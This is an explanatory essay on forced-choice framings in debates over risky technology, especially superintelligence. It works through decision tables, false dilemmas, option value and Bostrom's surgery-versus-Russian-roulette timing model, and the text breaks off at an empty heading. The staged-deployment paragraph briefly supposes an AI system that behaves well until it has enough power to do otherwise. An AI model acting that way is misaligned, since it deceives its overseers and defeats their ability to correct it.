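# Forced-Choice Framings in Arguments About Catastrophic Technology Bets

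## What a forced-choice framing is

A forced-choice framing is a description of a decision that makes one risky option look unavoidable. The person describing the decision leaves out options, declares an outcome inevitable, or treats the result of not acting as certain. People have argued this way about nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, and they now do so both for building artificial intelligence and for stopping its development.

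Two comparisons from the AI debate describe the same decision but support opposite conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He offers this in place of an older comparison, Russian roulette. One of the remarks he rejects is by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told a media roundtable in 2024 that private companies were playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reported the remark in a news item, *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*.

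Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what happens if you decline it. A one-in-six chance of death can be a very good bet for a patient who will die without surgery, but it is a terrible bet for someone playing Russian roulette, who could decline and go home unharmed. Similarly, two people could agree exactly on how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about building it, because they disagree about what will happen if it isn't built.

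### The parts of a decision

The option set is the list of actions among which a decision-maker is choosing. States of the world are the things outside the decision-maker's control that affect how each action turns out. An action and a state together produce an outcome, and each outcome has a value. The expected value of an action $A$ is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if one does $A$:

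$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the value of that outcome. Philosophers usually call this quantity "expected utility", and the standard advice is to choose the action that maximizes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone planning a long walk on a day with a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. The first two rows below are the encyclopedia's. The third is added here, on the assumption that an afternoon at home is worth 6 whatever the weather.

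| Action | Rain (60%) | No rain (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The walker should take the umbrella if the table has two rows, but should stay in if a third row adds that option. The forecast and the walker's feelings about getting wet are the same in both cases, and the sums in the first two rows are still correct. The encyclopedia's formal rules require the listed acts to cover every possibility, so the two-row table is complete only if it is already settled that the walker will go out.

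Changing the probabilities can also reverse the answer. If the chance of rain is 40% instead of 60%, leaving the umbrella is worth 6, which is more than taking it is worth.

The baseline is what one expects to happen without the proposed action. It is a forecast, although "doing nothing" sounds like a description of the present. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US guidance on analyzing regulations, with a proposed revision and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline. Agencies are to forecast the world without the regulation, allowing for changes in markets, in other rules and in how far people comply.

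In the umbrella case, taking the umbrella is worth 5, which is a gain of 1 over leaving it behind, worth 4. If a companion insists that rain is certain, leaving it behind is worth 0 and the gain grows to 5. If the walker would otherwise have stayed at home, worth 6, going for the walk with the umbrella is a loss of 1. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in all three comparisons, and only the alternative changes.

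All these changes come before any calculation. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) proposed that people first frame the acts, outcomes and contingencies of a decision and then evaluate them. Their best-known experiment changed only the wording of a problem, from 200 of 600 people threatened by a disease "will be saved" to 400 "will die". Both wordings describe the same outcome, so a person whose preference flips between them is inconsistent.

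In *Framing*, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2016) distinguishes this narrow sense of framing, redescribing a given problem, from a wide sense, which covers how one marks out the problem in the first place. Forced-choice framings mostly belong to the wide sense. A decision table with two options and one with three are different problems, so someone can choose differently in each without reasoning badly. Any error lies in the table and is, at least in principle, a factual one, such as omitting a third option that exists or relying on an overconfident forecast. Framing is not in itself a mistake, because, as Grüne-Yanoff points out, nobody can analyse a decision without delineating it somehow.

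### Three ways to force a choice

A forced-choice framing can reduce the options to two, such as "launch superintelligence now or never launch it." If another option exists, the premise that one must choose between the two is false, and the argument is a false dilemma. A short list of options can still be an honest simplification. Bostrom, for example, starts with now-or-never and then adds later launch dates.

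Leaving an option out changes the best choice only if the missing option was better than everything on the list. The walker could also have gone out in a diving suit, but the table doesn't need to include that because it already lists a better option. So a critic who finds a missing option also has to show that it is better than the listed ones.

An **inevitability claim** is the claim that someone will build a technology regardless of what a given actor, or everyone, decides. In the umbrella table, it moves "somebody builds it" from the rows (choices) to the columns (conditions outside the chooser's control), so building is treated like rain, as something to prepare for.

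Whether "a rival builds it" can count as a state depends on who is choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires acts and states to be logically independent, so that no state rules out any act. For a single company, "a rival builds it" can pass this test, since the company may still build or refrain. It fails the test when the chooser is all the world's developers and governments acting together, because if any of them builds, they have not all refrained.

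Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's belief that the heads of the main AI companies each want to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. In the AFP report carried by Courthouse News, Russell looks to world leaders, who can act collectively. If he is right, governments have the option to stop even though no chief executive does.

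**Treating the baseline as certain.** Suppose, for simplicity, that all that matters is whether a disaster happens. Let $p$ be the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching the technology causes the disaster (often called P(doom) for AI). Let $q$ be the chance of an equally bad result without the launch. Launching is then better exactly when $p < q$.

If $q$ is 1, launching is the better choice whether the probability of catastrophe from launching is 20% or 99%. Only proof that launching would certainly cause disaster could change the conclusion. If $q$ is 0, even a one-in-a-million risk is too much. Real arguments also count benefits and rarely treat the two disasters as equal, but treating the baseline as certain still makes $p$ look less important than it is.

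In practice the three tend to occur together. Imagine a company with four options: build at full speed, build slowly under strict conditions, build a narrower and safer system, or do not build. Someone says "it will be built anyway". Now "do not build" means standing aside while a rival builds the technology, rather than a world without it. If the rival is moving fast, building slowly or building the narrower system also starts to look like standing aside, which leaves only that and building at full speed. Someone then adds that the rival would certainly cause a disaster, and the company is choosing between its own risky project and ruin.

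Each step may have some support. But suppose the speaker, if pressed, would put 80% on each of three claims: that the rival will build regardless, that no middle course would help, and that the rival's version would end in disaster. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. The speaker's conclusion treats all three as settled, though by the speaker's own estimates they are only about as likely as not to all be true.

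### James's forced option

In *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture defending the right to religious faith without proof, the American philosopher William James distinguished forced options from avoidable ones. An option, in his usage, is a decision between two hypotheses, and it is forced when it rests on a "complete logical disjunction, with no possibility of not choosing". "Choose between going out with your umbrella or without it" is avoidable because one can stay in, which is the third row of the table above. "Either love me or hate me" is also avoidable, since one may be indifferent. But "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because anyone who doesn't accept the truth goes without it.

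A choice between A and not-A is logically forced, as in "Launch this system this year, or do not launch it this year." "Launch this system, or let a hostile state launch a worse one" is a choice between A and B, which is forced only if there are no other possibilities. In this case, neither launch might happen, or both might.

A speaker can easily swap one form for the other by starting with the choice nobody can deny, launch or do not launch, and then describing "do not launch" as if it meant the hostile state's victory. But not launching could mean a two-year delay, a treaty, a narrower system or outright abandonment, and these options may differ from one another in value as much as any of them differs from launching. If the decision-maker can pick among them, the fair comparison is between launching and the best of them.

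James's definition also counts against people who want to wait. He argues that when an option is forced, leaving the question open is itself a decision and carries its own risk of loss. He is writing about belief, but the point also applies to action. A government that postpones a launch to think has chosen not to launch for now, and any loss from the delay is a result of that choice.

An option can also be forced without it being clear which side to choose. James retells Pascal's wager, in which one must either believe in God or not, and an infinite reward makes belief the only sensible bet. He then imagines a letter from the Mahdi, the redeemer expected in Islam, making the same promise and the same threat. James uses the letter to argue that such reasoning persuades only people who already find the belief a real possibility. The two wagers also show that a choice can be exhaustive and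 still badly described, because the "no" option in each includes accepting the other.

He calls a hypothesis "live" if it strikes the person considering it as a real possibility, and "dead" if it does not. He says that liveness depends on the individual thinker and is not a property of the hypothesis itself. Options seem to work much the same way. An international ban on some line of research may be dead to an executive and live to a diplomat who has negotiated one before. If everyone in a meeting finds the ban dead, they will leave it off their list of options, even though nobody there has shown that it cannot be done.

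Some choices really are forced. A pilot whose engines have all failed will come down within minutes. The inevitability claim is true, the option set contains a few fields and a river, and the baseline is close to certain. Someone who objects that the pilot is using a forced-choice framing is right, but the objection does not give the pilot a better place to land. Identifying the framing helps a listener see which premises to check. It does not refute the argument, and the risky option may still be the best one after those premises are checked.

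### What makes a technology bet catastrophic

A technology bet is catastrophic when the possible loss is vast, irreversible, and borne by people who did not choose to take the risk. Most bets on new technology are nothing like this. If a company spends its money on a drug that fails, it has lost the money, but it or somebody else can try again.

The first two features are close to what James meant by a "momentous" option. His example was an invitation to join a North Pole expedition, probably the only one a person would ever receive. By contrast, he called an option trivial if the opportunity will come again, if little is at stake, or if the person can reverse the decision when it proves unwise.

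When the stakes are this large, small errors in describing the choice matter a great deal. For a technology that could kill everyone, a mistake of one percentage point in the probability of catastrophe corresponds to about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion. Because the outcome is irreversible, nobody can go back and take an option that the framing left out. Delay also has irreversible effects, since people who die while a life-saving technology waits cannot be brought back, and Bostrom's surgery comparison depends on this.

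The third feature is absent from James's polar expedition, where the explorer risks his own life, and from ordinary surgery, where the patient consents. Russell objects to this feature when he says, in remarks that Bove reports, that governments are letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". It also affects how to draw up the table. A company deciding alone may count its own bankruptcy as the disaster that follows from holding back. That bankruptcy would matter little to nearly everyone else exposed to the risk, so their baseline should not count it as a catastrophe.

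## False dilemmas and the options they leave out

The simplest forced-choice argument offers two options and rules one out. Either we build the technology now or we never build it; never building it is unacceptable; so we should build it now. Logicians call this pattern a disjunctive syllogism:

$$A \text{ or } B;\qquad \text{not } B;\qquad \text{therefore } A$$

The pattern is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The practical version replaces "not B" with "B is unacceptable". It is still valid if "unacceptable" means that we will not do B whatever the alternatives are. If it only means that B would be very bad, the argument fails, because A could be worse.

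If the speaker does mean that B is out, and the listener agrees, any fault must lie in the claim that A and B are the only options. In *Two is a Small Number*, the philosopher Govier (2007) finds the fault there nearly every time. She suggests that people call the mistake a fallacy, even though the fault is in a premise and not the reasoning, because the argument's clear structure keeps listeners from noticing that the premise is false.

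Tomic (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, gives a medical example: either the physician should prescribe pills or the symptoms will remain; the symptoms will not remain; so the physician should prescribe pills. Tomic responds by adding more options to the first premise, namely regular exercise, a course in some new skill and coaching to reduce stress. Ruling out lasting symptoms then shows only that the physician should prescribe pills, exercise or one of the others, which is not in itself a reason to withhold the pills. To conclude that the physician should prescribe exercise, Tomic adds the premise that pills are the wrong choice given the new alternatives. That premise would have to be defended on medical grounds.

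Tomic calls the pills argument an "unsound disjunctive syllogism" and keeps "false dilemma" for arguments in which each option leads to a bad result. For example, someone might argue that if you complain to your boss about his unfair treatment of a colleague, he will continue because you dared to complain, and if you keep quiet, he will continue because nobody objects, so he will continue either way. This argument also leaves out an option, such as asking the human resources department to speak to him. Textbooks often use one name for both kinds of argument, and the distinction matters little here because a missing option can undermine either.

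Sometimes the missing option is to do both. In logic, "A or B" normally allows for both, so learning that B is true tells you nothing about A. In one of Tomic's examples, a country either keeps immigration at its present level or helps refugees near the conflict they are fleeing. If it helps refugees near the conflict, it is a mistake to conclude that it will not keep immigration at its present level, because it can do both. It is the same mistake to think that a government already developing AI has thereby given up on negotiating limits to it.

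### Now, not now and never

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) quotes Aristotle's rule that contraries, unlike contradictories, can have something between them, and illustrates it with a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

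"We build now" and "we do not build now" are contradictories, so one of them must be true, but "we build now" and "we never build" are only contraries and are both false if we build later, as the middle row of this table shows.

| What happens | "We build now" | "We do not build now" | "We never build" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We build this year | true | false | false |
| We build in five years | false | true | false |
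| We never build | false | true | true |

Apart from differences in wording, a statement has only one contradictory, but it can have many contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives the philosopher Peter Geach's example, "Every cat detests every dog." Two of its contraries are "No cat detests every dog" and "There is no dog that every cat detests", which are different claims. The contraries of "we build now" include never building, building in five years, and building after a long series of tests is complete. Each of these implies "we do not build now", but none of them follows from it.

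An argument can slide from the contradictory to one of these contraries in a few short steps:

1. Either we build now or we do not build now.
2. If we do not build now, we will have to do without the technology.
3. Doing without it is unacceptable.
4. So we should build now.

The second line is a bold forecast, but it is easy to miss because it sounds like a restatement of the first. Speakers often leave it unsaid.

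Listeners can infer a false dilemma even when the speaker hasn't presented one. When someone says "I don't think it will rain", we usually hear "I think it won't rain", although the words also fit a person with no opinion. The *Negation* entry explains this as a disjunctive syllogism with a hidden premise, that the speaker has made up their mind one way or the other. Since the speaker denies thinking that it will rain, we infer that they think it won't. In the same way, a listener who assumes that the choice is now or never will hear "we shouldn't build this now" as a call never to build it. The person who wanted a two-year delay then has to defend a permanent ban. Likewise, someone who objects to a permanent ban can end up defending an immediate launch.

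Govier calls treating contraries as contradictories "the error of contrariety". In one of her examples, people judge that a practice must be either safe or unsafe, although there are plenty of cases in between. The linguist Horn, in *The Singular Square*, calls the premise behind such judgments a "polarizing disjunction" and gives political examples, from Mussolini's "with us or against us" to George W. Bush's version about the terrorists.

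Still, two contraries can exhaust the possibilities in a particular situation. Horn cites the nineteenth-century logician Christoph Sigwart, who observed that our knowledge of a subject sometimes lets us say that exactly one of two positive statements must be true. If a comet will pass the Earth only once, a space agency that wants to send a probe to it must launch now or never. Astronomers can say what will end the opportunity and when. Someone who makes a now-or-never claim about a technology needs evidence of the same kind. Sigwart remarked that the law that every statement is either true or false would be "an invincible weapon" if we could settle hard questions just by starting with "it is either so or so".

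### When a short list is fair

One obvious reply is that every practical argument leaves options out, because nobody can list everything a government might do about a new technology, and drawing up a longer list takes time. Govier imagines an ancestor who meets a sabre-toothed tiger and stops to consider singing to it instead of fighting or fleeing.

In *Something Called the ‘False Dilemma Fallacy’ (FDF)*, Conces and Walters (2023) raise the related objection that an omitted third option is not enough to make an "A or B" premise false. We ordinarily find out whether "A or B" is true by checking A and checking B, and the existence of C has no bearing on either. In their example, Sweden and Finland could either remain vulnerable to Russia or join NATO; they cannot remain vulnerable; so they could join NATO. The two countries could also have rewritten their 2014 joint defence plan so that an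 attack on one counted as an attack on the other. Conces and Walters would add this option to the premise and show that the conclusion no longer follows.

An "A or B" statement can be true even when other options exist. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so a forecast that the two would either stay vulnerable or join came true, whatever else they might have done. But someone advising a government needs the stronger premise that these are the only courses available, and a third available course makes that premise false. The weaker premise may still be true, but it isn't enough to support the advice.

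Conces and Walters also say their own list of three options may not be exhaustive, since neither is a security expert and they may have missed some arrangements. This is the harder problem, because if an incomplete list were enough to defeat an argument, every practical argument would fail. Govier responds to the complaint that accusations of false dichotomy have become trite by saying they may be frequent because the mistake is common. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone tell which accusations are justified.

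A workable standard is that a speaker may drop an option if the argument shows that it is infeasible or plainly worse than a remaining option.

An option should be called "infeasible" only if the people choosing could not carry it out. If it is merely difficult, the difficulty should be weighed when comparing it with the other options. For example, an inspection scheme that would take three years and a great deal of money may turn out to be too expensive, but calling it impossible rules it out before anyone can compare the expense with the harm it would prevent.

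One option "dominates" another, as decision theorists put it, if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The walker can rule out the diving suit without knowing the chance of rain, because an umbrella keeps him just as dry and is much less awkward in the sun. Building now rarely dominates waiting, because waiting loses something if the technology is safe but may gain a great deal if it is dangerous. So a speaker who wants to leave waiting off the list usually has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely and how large the gains and losses are.

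The argument must show its reasons so that other people can check them. A listener can investigate "We looked at a one-year delay and rejected it because our closest competitor is six months behind," but not "There is no alternative." Considering options in combination also helps, because two that fail separately may work together. For example, a safety test is useless without time to run it, and a delay may be useless if nobody runs a test.

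### What "build or never build" omits

The most obvious missing option is to postpone the decision, either for a fixed period or until some event. The value of waiting depends entirely on what people learn or prepare in the meantime.

A developer could instead launch the system only once it passes a test, rather than on a set date. This requires a test that the system could fail and somebody with the authority to stop the launch if it does.

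Developers could also build a narrower system, such as a program that only designs proteins. It would offer some of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence and have fewer ways of causing a disaster, but it would give up the other benefits. In a model by the economist Pindyck, a firm that faces uncertain demand and cannot reverse its investment should install much less plant capacity than it would if the investment were reversible, even when uncertainty is only moderate. Much of the firm's value then lies in the possibility of growing later. The reason for starting small with AI is similar, though this is only an analogy because a narrow system is not just a smaller quantity of a general one.

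Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users, or with few powers, and expanding its use or powers if nothing goes wrong. Drug trials work this way. The method depends on early harm being small and visible. It would offer little protection against an engineered virus that could escape from the first laboratory to handle it, or against a system that behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise.

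The last of these options is to limit the speed of development jointly with others, as the AI pacing proposals of 2026 would do. A company cannot do this alone, although it can offer to take part. The participants need some way of checking on each other, because the limit's effectiveness depends on those checks.

"Build or never build" leaves out a range of options that differ greatly in cost and in how much danger they remove. These options can all be combined. For example, several developers might agree to release narrow systems in stages, with each stage depending on a test.

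### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Waiting, testing and staged release all delay the irreversible step. Economists have studied the value of such delay since the 1970s, beginning with decisions about land and roads. When one of the possible actions is irreversible, option value is the benefit of keeping the choice open until more is known.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. If we preserve it this year, we can still develop it next year, but once we develop it we cannot restore it. If we may learn in the meantime what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning will miss. This extra value exists even for someone who cares only about average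 results, so the argument doesn't depend on an aversion to risk.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might simplify the problem by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average and treating the averages as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. They overlook that people will later know more about the true values, and could still act on that knowledge if the forest were standing.

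Dixit and Pindyck (1994) make the same point about company investment, stressing that the information a firm waits for will be better but never complete. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, a right to buy later at a known price. Investing uses up that right, or "kills" it, in Pindyck's word. Losing the option is a cost of investing, and a firm that invests as soon as expected benefits exceed the ordinary costs has ignored it. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs. Their model assumes that benefits and costs drift randomly over time, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure directly to a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

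Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a rule that is easier to apply here. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Waiting is not always the right choice. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its members on economic policy, says the case for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, all together. It adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as can the loss of benefits. Technology decisions may involve irreversible losses on both sides. Bostrom, for example, counts the deaths that occur during a delay against waiting.

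There are also technical limits. Some of the early results assumed that a decision-maker must develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions need modification when partial development is possible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect can fail altogether when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another, but its results also suggest that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized.

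### A worked example

Suppose building a technology now is worth +100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance it is dangerous. Never building it is worth 0.

$$EV(\text{build now}) = 0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times (-300) = 80 - 60 = 20$$

If the only options are building now and never building, building now is better by 20.

As a third option, the decision-maker can wait and run a test, then build the system if it passes and abandon it if it fails. The test catches 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. Choosing this option reduces the payoff by 5, which includes everything lost through the delay.

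| Case | Probability | What happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Built, worth +100 | +72 |
| Safe, wrongly blocked | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Abandoned, worth 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, passes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Built, worth −300 | −24 |
| Dangerous, caught | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Abandoned, worth 0 | 0 |

$$EV(\text{wait and test}) = 72 - 24 - 5 = 43$$

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as building now, even though the test is poor and misses two in every five dangerous systems. The test helps because it lets the decision-maker treat systems that pass differently from those that fail. Of the systems that pass, 10% are dangerous (0.08 out of 0.80), compared with 60% of those that fail (0.12 out of 0.20). Building a system that failed would have an expected value of −140. The calculation may undervalue waiting, since it assumes that nobody can repair a failed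 system and test it again.

Before subtracting its cost, waiting is worth 48, which is 28 more than building now. The difference is 36 from avoided disasters (0.12 × 300) minus 8 from safe systems wrongly blocked (0.08 × 100). Under Bernanke's rule, waiting is therefore the best option as long as it costs less than 28. If it costs more, the decision-maker should build now, whether or not a test is available.

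Economists measure the decision-maker's gain here in more than one way. The information is worth 28, which matches the OECD's description of what environmental economists call "quasi-option value". The ability to wait is worth 23 net of its cost (43 minus 20). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how quasi-option value relates to Dixit and Pindyck's concept.

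The third option also changes which disagreements matter. The next table keeps everything the same except the catastrophe probability.

| Catastrophe probability | Build now | Wait and test | Never build | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 74.5 | 0 | Build now |
| 10% | 60 | 64 | 0 | Wait and test |
| 20% | 20 | 43 | 0 | Wait and test |
| 35% | −40 | 11.5 | 0 | Wait and test |
| 50% | −100 | −20 | 0 | Never build |

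With only two options, building now is better if the probability of catastrophe is below 25%, and never building is better if it is above. An optimist who estimates 10% would therefore build now, while a pessimist who estimates 35% would never build. If waiting while the test runs is a third option, it is best for any probability between about 8% and 40%, so both should choose it even if they still disagree about the probability.

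### When waiting is worthless

The advantage of waiting in the example comes entirely from the test, and it disappears if any of three things goes wrong.

The decision-maker might learn nothing. Let $d$ be the share of dangerous systems that the test catches and $f$ the share of safe systems that it wrongly blocks. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, following the test is worth this much more than building now, before counting the cost of the delay:

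$$60d - 80f$$

With $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$ this is 28, as before. If the test catches only 10% of dangerous systems and still blocks 10% of safe ones, it is no better than chance, and the formula gives −2. The decision-maker would then do better to ignore the test and build, but would already have lost 5 by waiting. A delay that loses 5 is worthwhile only if a test that blocks 10% of safe systems catches at least 22% of dangerous ones. A pause without research fails this condition however long it lasts. So does a pause when the only way to learn about the danger is to build something, in which case a small first stage may be better than either waiting or launching in full.

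The opportunity might also close before the test is finished. If it is certain to close, waiting is worth −5, which is worse than never building. Otherwise, waiting is worth 48 times the chance that the opportunity survives, minus 5, which beats building now if that chance is above about 52%. This assumes that a lost opportunity is worth 0, the same as never building. If losing it would lead to disaster, as people who make race arguments often believe, the chance of survival would have to be higher for waiting to be better.

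Finally, the people in charge might ignore the result. If they will build whatever the test shows, waiting is worth 20 − 5 = 15, which is less than building at once. Testing also leaves them worse off if they have already decided to abandon the project. But they don't need to be fully committed to following the result. In the example, waiting beats building now if there is more than about an 18% chance that a failed test would stop the launch.

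## Doing nothing as certain death: the surgery argument

The worked example assigned a loss of only 5 to waiting and 300 to a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence would do far more harm than people usually assume, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

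The patient in the surgery argument has advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient would gain many more years in better health. Described this way, refusing surgery is a sure loss, and people often take bigger gambles to avoid one. So it matters whether the loss is as certain and as close as the comparison suggests.

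### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Without radical medical progress, everyone now alive will die within decades.
2. Aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that pursues the goals its makers intend, would bring that progress in time to help them.
3. Only people who already exist count.
4. One option is better than another if it gives those people more expected years of life.

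If all four are true, a high catastrophe probability can be worth accepting.

Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. He then assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He calls this assumption conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. Answering readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, he said he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk.

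Counting only existing people is a form of the person-affecting view, which holds that an action matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom adopts this view for this paper. An "impersonal" analysis would also count people who might be born later, and he leaves that for future work.

"Everyone dies" describes two very different futures. If nobody builds superintelligence, people die one at a time over the next century or so and their children and grandchildren carry on, whereas a launch that goes wrong kills everyone at once and leaves no one to carry on. If only the years of existing people count, the two futures differ only in how soon those people die, so a single sum can compare them.

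### The 97% threshold

Let $x$ be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. If it doesn't, each person can expect 1,400 more years. Launching now beats never launching when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

At a risk of 90%, for instance, launching still gives each person 140 expected years, against 40 without it.

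The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two life expectancies, and it stays fairly high even with much less hopeful assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, Bostrom finds that launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. If those lives were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

A commenter on Bostrom's post asked why we should assume everyone would get the longer life, when the rich might keep it for themselves. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only one in a hundred benefited, the threshold would be 25%. Unequal access has to be extreme before it changes the average much, although the average is a poor guide when 99 people share a risk for the benefit of one.

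### Letting the risk fall first

This model has two options, now and never. Bostrom himself calls it binary, and he goes on to ask how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. If the launch happens after $t$ years, his formula for the expected remaining years of someone alive today is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

Here $m_0 = 1/40$ is the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1 = 1/1400$ is the rate after a successful launch, $p_0$ is the catastrophe probability today, and $k$ is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. A fall of 10% a year means $k \approx 0.105$. The first term is the time a person expects to live before the launch. The second term is the product of the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years a person can then expect to live.

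Waiting slightly longer has three effects. People enjoy a little more of their present lives, the launch becomes safer, and some people die who would have lived to benefit from it. If the risk is currently $p$, the gains and the loss balance when

$$1+\frac{kp}{m_1}=\frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

Launching now is best if the risk is below $p^*$. Otherwise it is better to wait until the risk falls to $p^*$. The thresholds below come from putting the paper's values into this formula, and the paper does not list them itself.

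| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Launch now only if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3% |

The 97% figure applies only if waiting does not make the launch safer. If safety work halves the risk every year, even a 5% risk is too high to launch today.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's table gives a best wait of 9.4 years, and his formula gives these values for the three options:

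| Option | Expected remaining years per person |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 |
| Launch now | 700 |
| Wait 9.4 years, then launch | about 910 |

At the model's death rate, about 21% of the people now alive would die during the wait. But the risk at launch would fall from 50% to 19%, and a person's overall chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 50% to 64%. Someone who compared only "now" and "never" would correctly prefer now, but would lose 210 expected years per person by not considering the option of waiting.

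### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. He tries discounting, which makes years count for less the further away they are, and he tries making life after a successful launch twice as good. He also tries diminishing returns, so that ten extra years are worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

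He reports that these changes shift the recommendations but don't overturn the basic result. That holds well if safety work is fast and poorly if it is slow, as his figures for a 50% initial risk show. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | Best wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | none | 3.9 years |
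| 3% yearly discount | 29.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting also strongly affects the choice between now and never. A 3% annual discount rate has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to both annual death rates, and it cuts the threshold from 97% to 44%. The original figure was so high largely because it gave full weight to years many centuries away.

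The paper's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model with two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build AGI, and safety researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not deployed it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" early in the second phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that.

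If the initial risk in this scenario is 20% and the decision-maker could have AGI immediately, the best plan is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The launch would still come 8.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The calculation accounts for the safety work that a hurried project would skip, but not for any carelessness that hurrying might cause. It also assumes that the people who rushed to build the system would then stop for more than a year.

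Bostrom also adds safety tests. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails such a test 30% of the time. Under the best policy, the developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. Waiting for information therefore has option value, though Bostrom notes that this depends on people being willing to act on the results.

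So the paper as a whole does not present a false dilemma. Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted in the discussion under Bostrom's post that people would ignore such qualifications and use the surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

### How many people die during a delay

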